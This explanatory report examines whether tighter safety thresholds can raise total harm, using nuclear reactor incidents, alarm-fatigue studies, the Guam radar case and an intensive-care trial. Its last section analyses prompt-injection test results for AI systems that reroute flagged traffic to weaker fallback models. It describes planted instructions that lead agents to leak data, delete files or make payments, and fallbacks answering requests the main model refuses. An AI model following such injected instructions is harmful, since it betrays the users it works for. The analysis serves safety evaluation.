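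In the NRC's calculation, the trip setpoint had little effect on the rate of stuck valves. Multiplying 0.0806 openings a year by the 2% chance of sticking gives 1.6 stuck valves per 1,000 reactor-years, compared with 0.25 in the owners' report. This exceeds the limit of 1 per 1,000 described in one of the two evaluations, but the staff found it acceptable because it was within the range that an earlier risk study had given for small leaks and because the new setpoint barely changed it.

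Trip rates fell afterwards. *Babcock and Wilcox Owners' Group program*, a conference summary from the late 1980s, reports 4.5 trips per B&W plant in 1985, against an industry average of 4.3, and rates below the average since 1986. The restored setpoint may have helped, but the 1985 rate was already lower than the rate of 5.3 for the preceding five years, and the owners did not expect the first plant to request the new setting until early 1986. In May of that year, the B&W Owners Group (1986) also began a broad programme to reduce trips. The summary attributes the improvement to that programme, including its search for the root cause of every trip, and does not mention the setpoint.

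Owners of other designs were looking for similar changes. *Setpoint relaxation for scram reduction on C-E PWRs* examines plants built by Combustion Engineering, and *Reducing scrams by modifying reactor setpoints for a Westinghouse four-loop plant* examines one by Westinghouse. ("Scram" is another word for a trip.) The first paper lists lost electricity, needless challenges to equipment and nuisance to operators as reasons to avoid unnecessary trips. Of these, only the challenges to equipment directly affect safety.

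### Davis-Besse, 1985

The chance that a trip leads to something worse is not negligible, as an accident at Davis-Besse in Ohio showed while the owners were preparing their report. In a B&W plant, the reactor's heat boils water in two steam generators, and feedwater pumps replace what boils away. If the water runs out, the reactor loses its normal means of cooling. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs how this happened early on 9 June.

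| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:35:00 | One of the two main feedwater pumps stops |
| 1:35:30 | The reactor trips at 2,300 psi |
| 1:35:31 | A false signal starts to close the valves in both main steam lines |
| 1:40 | The other main pump, which runs on steam, no longer delivers water |
| 1:41:08 | An operator presses the wrong buttons and cuts off both steam generators from the emergency pumps |
| 1:41:31 to 1:41:44 | Both emergency pumps stop because their turbines run too fast |
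| 1:42 | A supervisor cancels the mistaken command, but the emergency water valves stay shut |
| 1:51:30 | Water from a small backup pump reaches one steam generator |
| By 1:55 | Both emergency pumps deliver water |

The steam generators had essentially boiled dry before any water reached them. The operators still brought the plant to a stable shutdown, with no major damage and no abnormal release of radioactivity.

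The trip threshold was one of three kinds of strictness that played a part. The plant was already reducing power, and an operator was spraying water into the steam space of the cooling system to hold the pressure below 2,300 psi. If the setpoint had been 2,355 psi, this power reduction might have succeeded. The owners' list of avoidable trips includes three that began when a feedwater pump stopped, one of them at full power. But nobody knows how high the pressure would have gone that night.

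Another was the protection against a broken steam line. When it detects a break, it closes valves to isolate the damaged steam generator so that pumps stop feeding water into it. The false signal came one second after the reactor trip. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), an advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record, traces it to a replacement pressure instrument that had already caused two false actuations, while the original had caused none. The operators had changed the detector, which is closer to retraining a classifier than to moving its threshold.

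The operator's mistake then made the same system act a second time. He saw the water level falling and meant to start the emergency pumps early by sending the low-water signal, but he pressed the buttons for low steam pressure instead. Those buttons signaled broken lines at both steam generators, so the system isolated both, as designed. The safeguard's correct response to one accident removed the protection against another, and this kind of failure calls for a non-coherent fault tree.

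A stricter requirement also slowed the recovery. The backup pump that delivered the first water ran on electricity rather than steam. Until January 1985, operators could start it from the control room with a single switch. The utility then closed four of the pump's valves by hand and removed its fuses, because the pump's pipes ran through the rooms that housed the emergency pumps and might break in an earthquake. People who had practised restoring the pump needed 15 to 20 minutes. The assistant shift supervisor did it in about four minutes, working at four different places in the plant.

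The concern about the pipes was reasonable, since one break could have disabled both emergency pumps. But the isolation, which involved no threshold, protected against a rare break by making the pump harder to use in any other loss of feedwater.

Strictness was not the main cause of the accident. According to the NRC team, pressing the buttons would have had no significant consequences if the emergency equipment had then worked. *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event*, a summary by the plant's owner, cites design deficiencies in the pumps and the break-protection system, equipment failures, and poor layout of the controls. The NRC's *Issue 122* lists the shared failure of the emergency water valves among the problems that needed short-term action.

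The relief valve's behavior showed the limits of the 1979 changes. As the reactor heated up, the valve opened three times, and the third time it failed to close until an operator shut a backup valve behind it. The lower trip setpoint was supposed to help prevent this failure, but the reactor had tripped at that setpoint almost 16 minutes earlier and the valve still stuck open. The owners' calculation had left out total losses of feedwater because such losses can open the valve wherever the trip is set.

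### Fukushima Unit 1

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the relevant safeguard also protected against broken pipes, and the important factor was its behaviour when it lost power. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which cool steam from the reactor in tubes that run through a tank of water and let the condensed water flow back by gravity. They need no pumps, but their pipes leave the containment building, so a broken pipe could release radioactive steam. A detection circuit closes the valves if it detects a flow consistent with a break.

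The designers made the circuit fail safe, so losing control power had the same effect as detecting a break. When the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment on 11 March 2011, the circuit lost power and signaled the valves to close. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded in its 2011 interim report that the condensers had lost nearly all their cooling function as a result, and that neither the operators nor their headquarters understood this in time.

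It is uncertain how much harm the closure did. Before the wave, the operators had been starting and stopping the condensers by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and they had shut a valve on each one shortly before the power failed. Even without the closing signal, they would have had to reopen a valve with no reliable power. It is also unknown how far the valves inside the containment closed, because they ran on a different power supply and may have stopped partway.

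This case concerns a design rule rather than a threshold. Having valves close when power is lost is the conservative choice if a pipe breaks, but in a blackout it shuts off the cooling that works without pumps. Designers of an AI system face the same choice when they decide whether a crashed classifier should let every request through or block them all.

### Diesel tests and pipe supports

The clearest cases of regulators officially relaxing strict reactor requirements involve requirements that wore equipment out or interfered with its operation. American plants have diesel generators that power the emergency pumps if the grid fails. Regulators license plants on the assumption that the grid fails at the same moment as the largest pipe breaks, so the generators typically have to start and reach full speed in about ten seconds. Plants used to show that they could do this by frequently fast-starting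 a cold engine, and they had to test more often after failures, in the worst case every three days.

The NRC staff concluded in Generic Letter 84-15, sent to all reactor operators in July 1984, that these tests were wearing out the engines. The staff recommended fewer fast starts from cold, and oiling and warming the engine before most tests, as manufacturers advised. Plants would still have to demonstrate a fast start from cold about twice a year, because the design-basis accident requires one.

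A simple model shows how frequent testing can backfire. Suppose a standby engine develops a hidden fault with probability λ per day, and only a test reveals it. If tests are *T* days apart, the fault lasts *T*/2 days on average. If each test also costs *w* days of availability, through wear and the repairs it leads to, the engine is unavailable for a fraction of the time of about

λ*T*/2 + *w*/*T*.

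A hypothetical engine with λ = 0.0005 and *w* = 0.25 is unavailable 1.6% of the time if tested monthly and 8.4% if tested every three days. Testing more often after failures is therefore self-defeating if the tests cause the failures, but it makes sense if *w* is small, because more tests then find faults sooner. The NRC staff relied mainly on engineering judgement about wear, without a controlled comparison of plants on different schedules.

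Pipe supports raised a similar conflict. Plants surrounded large pipes with heavy steel restraints to keep them from whipping around if they suddenly broke completely. They also attached snubbers to protect the pipes in earthquakes. A snubber lets a pipe expand slowly as it heats but locks when the pipe moves suddenly. If it locks when it shouldn't, it can strain the pipe during every normal heating and cooling.

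The NRC's Piping Review Committee examined pipe restraints and snubbers in NUREG-1061, published in 1984 and 1985. Restraints made welds harder to inspect and exposed workers to more radiation, and a badly fitted restraint could stop a pipe from expanding when it needed to. The committee also found that designing pipes to be very stiff against earthquakes could make them less reliable in normal operation. It favoured more realistic earthquake calculations, which would allow plants to remove many snubbers.

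The NRC then changed General Design Criterion 4, the rule that had required protection against whipping pipes. From 1986, operators could leave out the restraints on the main cooling pipes of pressurised-water reactors if they showed that a sudden break was extremely unlikely. In 1987 the NRC extended this to other pipes that met the same test. The argument is that a crack in such a pipe would leak noticeably long before the pipe broke. The NRC still required emergency cooling and the containment to be designed for a complete break.

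The diesel tests and pipe supports were stricter requirements, not tighter thresholds. They show that a regulator can come to see its own precaution as harmful. They are weaker evidence of how much harm the precautions did, because the NRC acted on analysis and engineering experience, and operators stood to save money each time.

### What incident records can establish

Incident reports are good evidence that a mechanism exists. Davis-Besse showed that protection against a broken steam line can cut off a reactor's cooling. The same plant had a milder incident five months earlier, in January 1985. According to the NRC's *Precursor Description and Analysis*, the system responded to a low water level by tripping the reactor and isolating the main feedwater, and one emergency pump then became unavailable.

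The reports cannot show how often strictness does harm, because investigations begin with something that went wrong. A trip that prevents damage is usually logged but not investigated. Five cases of harm would be alarming if regulators had tightened 50 settings and requirements over the period, but reassuring if they had tightened 5,000. None of these sources gives that total or counts the cases in which strictness helped.

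Mattimoe's letter comes closest to such a count. In it, Mattimoe considers whether stricter settings would have prevented past relief-valve openings, and whether the old settings would have avoided the trips that followed the change. Both assessments rely on judgement instead of calculation. The assessment of the openings also treats the two pressure settings together, although the later simulations suggest that one of them accounted for nearly all of the effect.

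The operating record is also too short to show a change in the rate of severe accidents. Suppose the 1979 settings had doubled the frequency of core damage at the seven plants from 1 to 2 in 10,000 reactor-years. Over the 35 reactor-years that the owners studied, the expected number of core-damage accidents would have risen from 0.0035 to 0.007, and the plants would almost certainly have had none in either case. The owners could detect a doubling in trips only because trips happen several times a year.

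An AI developer has far more data on false alarms than a reactor owner does. One day of the invented stack's traffic is enough to measure how a new threshold changes the number of flags, and unlike a reactor owner, the developer can test the threshold on a random sample of accounts. But catastrophic misuse is as rare in the developer's records as core damage is in a reactor's. The developer would have to count an intermediate event that happens more often, such as a planted harmful request getting past every safeguard, and record the results of every threshold change, including those that went well.

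## Experiments and field records on people who answer alarms

A reactor shuts down automatically when its pressure reaches the trip setpoint, but many other safeguards can only alert a person, who then decides what to do. If people discount alarms that are often wrong, a tighter threshold can lead them to catch fewer harmful cases by producing more false alarms. Laboratory experiments support this prediction, but the best field evidence, from air traffic control, does not.

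### Response rates that follow reliability

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted them with cockpit alarms. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, so a student who expected 25% to be true answered about one in four. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

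Psychologists call the majority's behaviour probability matching, and it can mean that people answer fewer true alarms after a threshold is tightened. Suppose a loose threshold produces 100 alarms, of which 75 are true, and a tight one produces 360, of which 90 are true. Someone who matches and cannot tell the alarms apart answers about 56 true alarms at the loose threshold and only about 22 at the tight one. In general, if *H* of *N* alarms are true, this person answers *H*²/*N* true ones. Tightening increases *H* by 20% in this example, so the person answers more true alarms only if the total number of alarms grows by less than 44%.

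Matching is also a poor strategy for the person doing it. When a quarter of alarms are true, answering all of them is best if a correct response prevents more than three times the harm that a needless one causes. Otherwise, answering none is best. Answering a random quarter never beats the better of these two strategies. Since some people match anyway, a designer cannot predict how people will respond just by working out what they should do.

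The experiment did not test alarms as unreliable as those in the invented AI stack, where 1 flag in 527 is correct at the tight threshold. A reviewer who acted on flags only as often as they are correct would ignore nearly all of them. But reviewers can read the request before they decide, and this may matter more than how often the flags are right.

### False alarms against misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment on people who could check the alarms themselves. The researchers paid 32 undergraduates to do two tasks at once and told them to give both equal priority. One task was to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick. The other was to watch a gauge and press a key when its value left a safe range, which counted as a system failure. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the safe range changed every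 30 seconds.

After some practice, each student did 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. One group worked without help. The others had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, another often raised false alarms, and another often missed failures. The two faulty aids were each right in 48 of the 80 trials, so they resembled a single detector set first to a very tight threshold and then to a very loose one. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

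| Aid | Failures announced | False alerts | Students' sensitivity | Average response time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Sensitivity measures how well the students told failures from normal readings. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid, which announced every failure, scored lower than those with the miss-prone aid and those with no aid.

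Students whose aid gave false alerts agreed with 93% of its true alerts, but took 1.69 seconds to respond, against 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, probably because they were checking the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alerts. Students with the miss-prone aid accepted every alert and overlooked only 5% of the failures that the aid missed.

People using the false-alarm-prone aid missed about 7% of failures, though the aid itself missed none, while people using the miss-prone aid missed only about 4%, though that aid missed 80%. Each of these groups had only seven or eight students, so the difference of three percentage points could be due to chance. Even so, the aids' own miss rates were no guide to how many failures person and aid would miss together.

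Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, even in trials where their aid stayed silent. This suggests that they kept looking at the gauge, although they had good reason to ignore it until they heard an alert. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the aid as generally unreliable, whichever error it makes. The extra alerts may also have distracted the students.

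An earlier experiment had suggested the same thing. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone with a 60% reliable aid. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alerts drew the participants' attention to the instruments the alerts were based on and away from their other tasks, though the experiment was too small for a firm conclusion.

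### Air traffic controllers

Experienced professionals may behave differently. Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when their radar system predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, how long the response took and whether the aircraft came too close.

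The alerts were false 47% of the time. Wickens and colleagues found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true ones, which suggests that controllers had not learned to distrust the alerts. False alerts were also not associated with aircraft coming too close together. Controllers had often dealt with the problem before the alert appeared.

Alert reliability does not explain why the students and the controllers behaved differently. In the laboratory, 40 of the false-alarm-prone aid's 72 alerts (56%) were true, compared with 53% of the controllers' alerts.

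A more likely explanation is that controllers usually know what is happening before an alert sounds, because their main job is to follow the aircraft on radar. The students, by contrast, had to take their attention off the joystick task to read an awkward gauge. When people are already watching what an alert concerns, alerts can be wrong fairly often without doing much damage.

Training and stakes probably matter too. A controller who ignores a true alert risks a collision, whereas a student risked part of a performance bonus. Experience may also teach controllers to recognise the situations that cause false alerts. But training cannot fully explain the difference, since frequent false alarms did not reduce the accuracy of the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments either.

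The field study was also less likely to detect an effect. It compared five facilities that may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false-alert rates, which were not assigned at random. It could have missed a modest loss of trust. The result is good evidence against a large effect at these facilities, where about half of the alerts were false.

Other air traffic systems have much higher rates of nuisance alerts, but the studies that report them do not show how controllers respond to true alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at facilities handling aircraft between airports. They based these estimates partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded. A true alert that controllers ignored could be counted as a nuisance,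 so the figures cannot show whether controllers ignore true alerts.

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a more extreme case in West African airspace. Experts reviewed all 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 false. The two true alerts were far too few to measure a response rate.

Watching the situation before an alarm sounds seems to protect the controllers, but people who review AI requests often can't do this. Someone who reads only flagged conversations cannot notice a harmful one before the flag, and may know nothing about the user's earlier behaviour. The controllers' record is therefore more reassuring about a security analyst who watches an account continuously than about a reviewer working through a queue.

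### The disabled warning at Guam

False alarms can also lead an organisation to switch a safeguard off. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill about three miles from Guam's airport while approaching at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

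Guam's radar had software that warned controllers when an aircraft flew too low or was about to. From 1990 it covered the area within 55 nautical miles of the radar. It gave so many nuisance warnings that in 1993 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prepared a version that blocked every warning within 54 nautical miles. That version covered only a ring one mile wide, about 3.6% of the original area, which did not include the airport.

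The new version came into use in February 1995. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff reportedly agreed to use it until they found a better solution, but no record of the agreement exists. FAA evaluators noted in July 1995 that the warnings were off, and treated this as information that required no action. A software update in 1996 kept the change, and the next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it.

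In a simulation after the crash, the original system gave a warning 64 seconds before impact. The controller would have had to call the airport tower, and the tower would have had to call the crew. The NTSB concluded that there was enough time for this, and listed the FAA's decision to block the warnings as a contributing factor. It identified the probable cause as the captain's failure to prepare and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to check what he was doing.

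It is less certain that the warning would have saved the aircraft, because people missed other warnings that night. The controller had stopped monitoring the flight. A second radar system, whose warnings still worked, displayed a warning from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it, and he did not notice. But that warning was only visual, and the disabled system would also have made a sound.

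The cockpit had its own warning system, which called out the aircraft's height above the ground. The NTSB thought the crew seemed confused by the callouts. When the system warned that the aircraft was descending too fast, the first officer replied that the rate was okay. If the captain had begun to climb at a callout 12 seconds before impact, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet.

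The FAA restored Guam's low-altitude warnings 17 days after the accident, with settings adjusted to reduce false alarms. Controllers still received about 18 nuisance warnings a day, but the system covered the airport again. The FAA could therefore have reduced false alarms earlier without removing almost all coverage. It also flight-tested the software at 23 sites and found an area in Florence, South Carolina, where warnings were blocked without its knowledge.

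Guam suggests that a developer should ask how long a strict threshold will stay in use. In the invented stack, the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests at the tight threshold and 80% at the loose one. If staff turn it off for a fraction *u* of the time because of false alarms, the tight setting catches more only if

0.95(1 − *u*) > 0.80.

If an alarm with a tight threshold is off more than about 16% of the time, a loose threshold is better, assuming that staff leave the looser alarm on. Guam's warnings had been off for 30 months when the aircraft crashed.

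### Approving an AI agent's actions

Some AI agents, such as those that write and run code, ask the user for permission before doing something risky. The user acts as a safeguard, and tightening means the agent asks about more of its actions. This resembles Dixon and colleagues' experiment, since the user has other work to do and checking a long command takes effort. However, the agent usually waits for an answer, so a slow response delays the work rather than causing a miss.

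The share of prompts that users accept is a poor measure of how carefully they check. If 1 in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, a user who judges every action correctly accepts 99.9% of prompts, and one who never reads them accepts 100%. Developers need to know how many harmful actions users reject. They could measure this by planting simulated harmful actions, as in the test for overloaded reviewers, and randomly assigning users to receive few or many prompts.

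Such an experiment should include actions that never trigger a prompt. Like the controllers, a user who follows an agent's work may notice a mistake without being asked, and frequent prompts might encourage that vigilance or replace it. The experiment should also record how many users turn the prompts off, which is often much easier than it was for the FAA to change its radar software.

If a tighter setting made users both less attentive to prompts and more likely to turn them off, the two effects would compound. Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions, and asks users about 6 of them at a loose setting and 9 at a tight one. If users reject 90% of the harmful actions they are asked about at the loose setting, they stop 5.4. If they reject 80% at the tight setting, they stop 7.2. But if more than a quarter of users then turned the prompts off, users at the tight setting would stop fewer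 harmful actions on average than users at the loose one.

### A tighter limit on blood sugar

The alarm studies measure accuracy and response times, which capture only part of the harm that a stricter setting might cause or prevent. In a rare intensive care trial, researchers randomly assigned people to a tighter limit and counted deaths from every cause. The trial is relevant because controlling one danger more strictly appears to have increased total deaths. However, it tested a treatment target rather than a stack of safeguards, and it did not involve distrust of alarms.

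Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* describes how doctors came to treat high blood sugar aggressively. In 2001, a single-centre trial of 1,548 surgical patients found that keeping blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) reduced deaths. A second trial there, with 1,200 medical patients, found less illness but no reduction in deaths. Many professional organisations then recommended tight control, and hospitals adopted it fairly quickly.

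*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators, 2009) tested a similar target at many hospitals. The trial enrolled adults likely to need at least three days of intensive care and randomly assigned them to tight or conventional control. *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome* gives the trial's size as 6,104 patients and reports the death rates.

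| | Tight control | Conventional control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blood sugar target | 81–108 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL or less |
| Deaths within 90 days | 27.5% | 24.9% |

The difference is 2.6 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 38 patients treated. The odds of dying were 14% higher with tight control (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%). The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence of harm, but the true increase could be small.

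Tight control also made the odds of a severe episode of low blood sugar 14.7 times as high, according to 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical research. The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) says it is unknown whether the additional deaths were caused by these episodes, by lower blood sugar in general or by the insulin itself.

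The investigators could detect the harm without knowing its cause because they counted all deaths. If they had counted only episodes of high blood sugar, tight control would probably have looked like an improvement. The conflict with the 2001 result is also a reason not to rely on one site, although the trials differed in their patients as well as in the number of hospitals.

NICE-SUGAR could detect a 10% relative increase in deaths because about a quarter of its patients died. If an AI developer compared two thresholds in this way and serious harm occurred in only 1 in 10,000 accounts, it would need about 16 million accounts in each group, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase.

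## Tests of AI systems with their safeguards switched on

Rather than wait for rare accidents, a developer can attack its own system thousands of times and count how often the attacks succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, reports such tests. Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, one kind of attack, included its fallback models for the first time.

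Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them comes close to an experiment in which only the safeguards change. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. For biology and AI research, the fallback is Claude Opus 5.

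### Where the attacks succeeded

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material, such as an email, that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a security company, ran several prompt-injection tests on Fable 5.1. The results below do not include the effect of prompt-injection probes, a further layer of detectors that Anthropic runs in many of its products.

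| Test | Share sent to a fallback | Successes on a fallback | Successes on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark of 1,804 collected attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Coding, original automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | about 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |

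Anthropic reports an overall success rate of 56.87% for the stronger coding attacker. The 89% figure follows from that rate because every successful attack was on a fallback. The approximate counts for computer and browser use are calculated from the published percentages.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) concludes that the classifiers route the riskiest-looking traffic to the least robust model, making the safety mechanism the weakest part of the product. If this is right, tightening a classifier's threshold would send more attacks to that model, which could raise expected harm.

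On the benchmark of collected attacks, the success rate was 0.06% against the fallback and 0.07% against Fable 5.1, so Anthropic concludes that fallbacks do not make the system less robust there. But the fallback's rate is based on a single success, so its true rate could be as high as about 0.34%, almost five times the rate measured for Fable 5.1.

The two models also handled different kinds of tasks. About half of the coding runs went to the fallback, compared with fewer than 10% of runs in computer use and tool use. On this benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time in coding and 4.1% in computer use. The fallback therefore received more of the attacks that were easy to resist, and if it were as robust as Fable 5.1, attacks on it should have succeeded less often. The same benchmark gave similar results for the earlier Fable 5, with 60% of runs rerouted and attack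 success rates of 1.13% on the fallback and 1.43% on the model itself. Those rates are high enough to compare more reliably, but differences in the tasks could still hide a weaker fallback.

### The selection problem

A classifier can produce a gap like the one in the coding results, where the fallback did much worse than the main model, even when both models are equally robust. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are strong and succeed half the time on either model, and 900 are weak and never succeed. The classifier flags all the strong attempts and 100 of the weak ones, and sends them to the fallback. The fallback then fails on 50 of its 200 attempts, and the main model on none of its 800. With the classifier off, the main model would receive all 1,000 attempts and would also fail on 50.

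The sound comparison runs the same requests with and without rerouting. Without it, the question is how far selection could explain the results.

In the original coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and never succeeded in nine of them. Those nine account for 1,800 attempts, more than enough to include the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may therefore have answered only attempts at scenarios that this attacker could not break on any model, which could explain much of the test's result.

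That explanation doesn't hold for the stronger attacker's test, because the attacker broke the fallback at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. The other two scenarios had at most 400 attempts between them, so at least 2,426 of Fable 5.1's 2,826 direct answers came from those 38. For selection to account for the whole gap, the classifier would have to separate almost perfectly the attempts that would succeed from those that would fail, even within a single scenario.

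The classifiers might fire whenever the main model begins to follow a planted instruction, in which case the fallback would take over an attack that had already worked. The results for Fable 5 make this less likely. Its classifiers fired more readily than those of Fable 5.1, yet the stronger attacker still had some successes against Fable 5 itself, so following a planted instruction did not always trigger them. Anthropic could check this directly by recording when the fallback took over in each successful attempt.

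Tests from before Anthropic included fallbacks avoid the problem, because no classifier sorted the attacks between the models. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company that summarised Anthropic's June system card, reports that attacks in a coding test succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. The results in the card itself are more mixed. According to Anthropic, the model behind Fable 5 had the best result up to that time on Gray Swan's benchmark, but its scores on coding and computer use fell between those of Opus 4.8 and another model, Mythos Preview.

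Opus 4.8 also seems weaker against prompt injection than Opus 5, the other fallback. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In the September card's browser tests, attacks succeeded in about 17% of the attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8, 2% of those that fell back to Opus 5 and 1% of those that Fable 5.1 answered. However, all 29 successes came from 10 of the 110 test environments, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of attempts.

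Opus 4.8 is therefore probably easier to attack than Fable 5.1, the model it replaces, though selection and the choice of attacks may both exaggerate the difference. Gray Swan trained the original coding attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browser attacks by testing them on Opus 4.7, so these attacks may suit Opus 4.8 better than a newer model. Attackers who practised on Fable 5.1 might do better against it. Running identical requests through both models would not correct for the bias from the choice of attacks.

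A less capable fallback is not necessarily easier to attack. Claude Sonnet 5, another of Anthropic's models, did not fall back in the original coding test, and attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts when it used extended thinking. The stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47%. If the fallback is the weak point, a developer can replace it without changing the threshold.

### How much damage a fallback can do

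A weaker fallback gives less help to a user who is trying to misuse the model, which limits the damage. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts in a test on an old version of Firefox. Opus 5 succeeded in 131. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired throughout the company's cyber capability tests, so it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does.

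That argument does not apply to prompt injection, where the victim is the user. Gray Swan's scenarios include leaking private data, destroying files and making unwanted payments. An agent needs little skill to delete a file it already has access to, so a weaker model may do as much damage as a stronger one. The cyber classifier may therefore increase harm to users from prompt injection, even if a test that measures only harm caused by malicious users shows an improvement.

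Other layers reduce the loss. Turning on the prompt-injection probes cut the original coding attacker's success rate against the Fable 5.1 system from 9.26% to 2.05%, and the stronger attacker's from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browser test, no attacks succeeded under Anthropic's strongest protection, which adds a classifier that can block an agent's actions. Anthropic checked by hand the browser attacks that had succeeded without this protection and judged that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

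These numbers come from demanding tests and don't represent ordinary use. The coding attackers could practise on the scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually have neither advantage. The rerouting rates are also unusual. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch announcement for the earlier pair, reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions.

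### The alignment audit

Anthropic also audited the general behaviour of the two products. One AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad conduct, and another scored the result. The scenarios, about 720 in all, included deception, cooperation with misuse and unrequested harmful actions. Because both products faced the same scenarios, the selection problem affects the audit less than the attack tests, although conversations can still diverge once the models answer differently.

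The version of Mythos 5.1 with fallback models scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. Anthropic says this is because the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, though they may be less capable of giving dangerous help. The company says it saw the same effect with Opus 5.

If the explanation is correct, a classifier's flag led to answers that the main model would have refused to give, which is direct evidence that the stack is not a coherent system.

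However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of fallbacks. The tested Mythos 5.1 had the same classifiers as Fable 5.1, except those for cybersecurity, and its classifiers could stop a conversation but not pass it to another model. The audit therefore compares a fallback with a block for flagged biology requests, and a fallback with no classifier for cybersecurity requests.

The cyber results are more useful for judging a threshold, since having no classifier is like having an extremely loose one. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on helping with forbidden cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributes to the missing cyber classifiers. So the classifiers did reduce the behaviour they targeted, even though the system as a whole scored slightly worse. The overall score averages many kinds of behaviour, and it is unclear how much of the decline came from cyber requests.

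The scores also don't measure expected harm. Anthropic says that when misuse scores are this low, they mostly reflect whether a model will give slight help, not how dangerous that help is. A fallback that gives poor answers to a few more bad requests could score worse and still do less harm. The audit also used Claude Mythos 5 as its judge and as one of its investigators, so the results depend on one Claude model's assessment of another.

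### What changing the threshold would add

None of these tests varied a threshold. They show how a system behaves at the setting its developer chose and, in the audit, how that system compares with a different arrangement. A classifier could be worth having even if tightening its threshold would do harm.

In a hypothetical test, a developer runs 1,000 attacks through both the main model and the fallback and records the classifier's score for each attack.

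| Classifier score | Attacks | Succeed on main model | Succeed on fallback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High, rerouted at both thresholds | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Medium, rerouted only at the tight threshold | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| Low, never rerouted | 600 | 1 | 5 |

With no classifier, 63 attacks succeed. At the loose threshold, the fallback handles the 200 attacks with high scores, and the number of successful attacks falls to 43. At the tight threshold, the fallback also handles those with medium scores, and the number rises to 51. The classifier helps at either setting, but fewer attacks succeed at the loose one. With different figures in the middle row, tightening the threshold would help instead.

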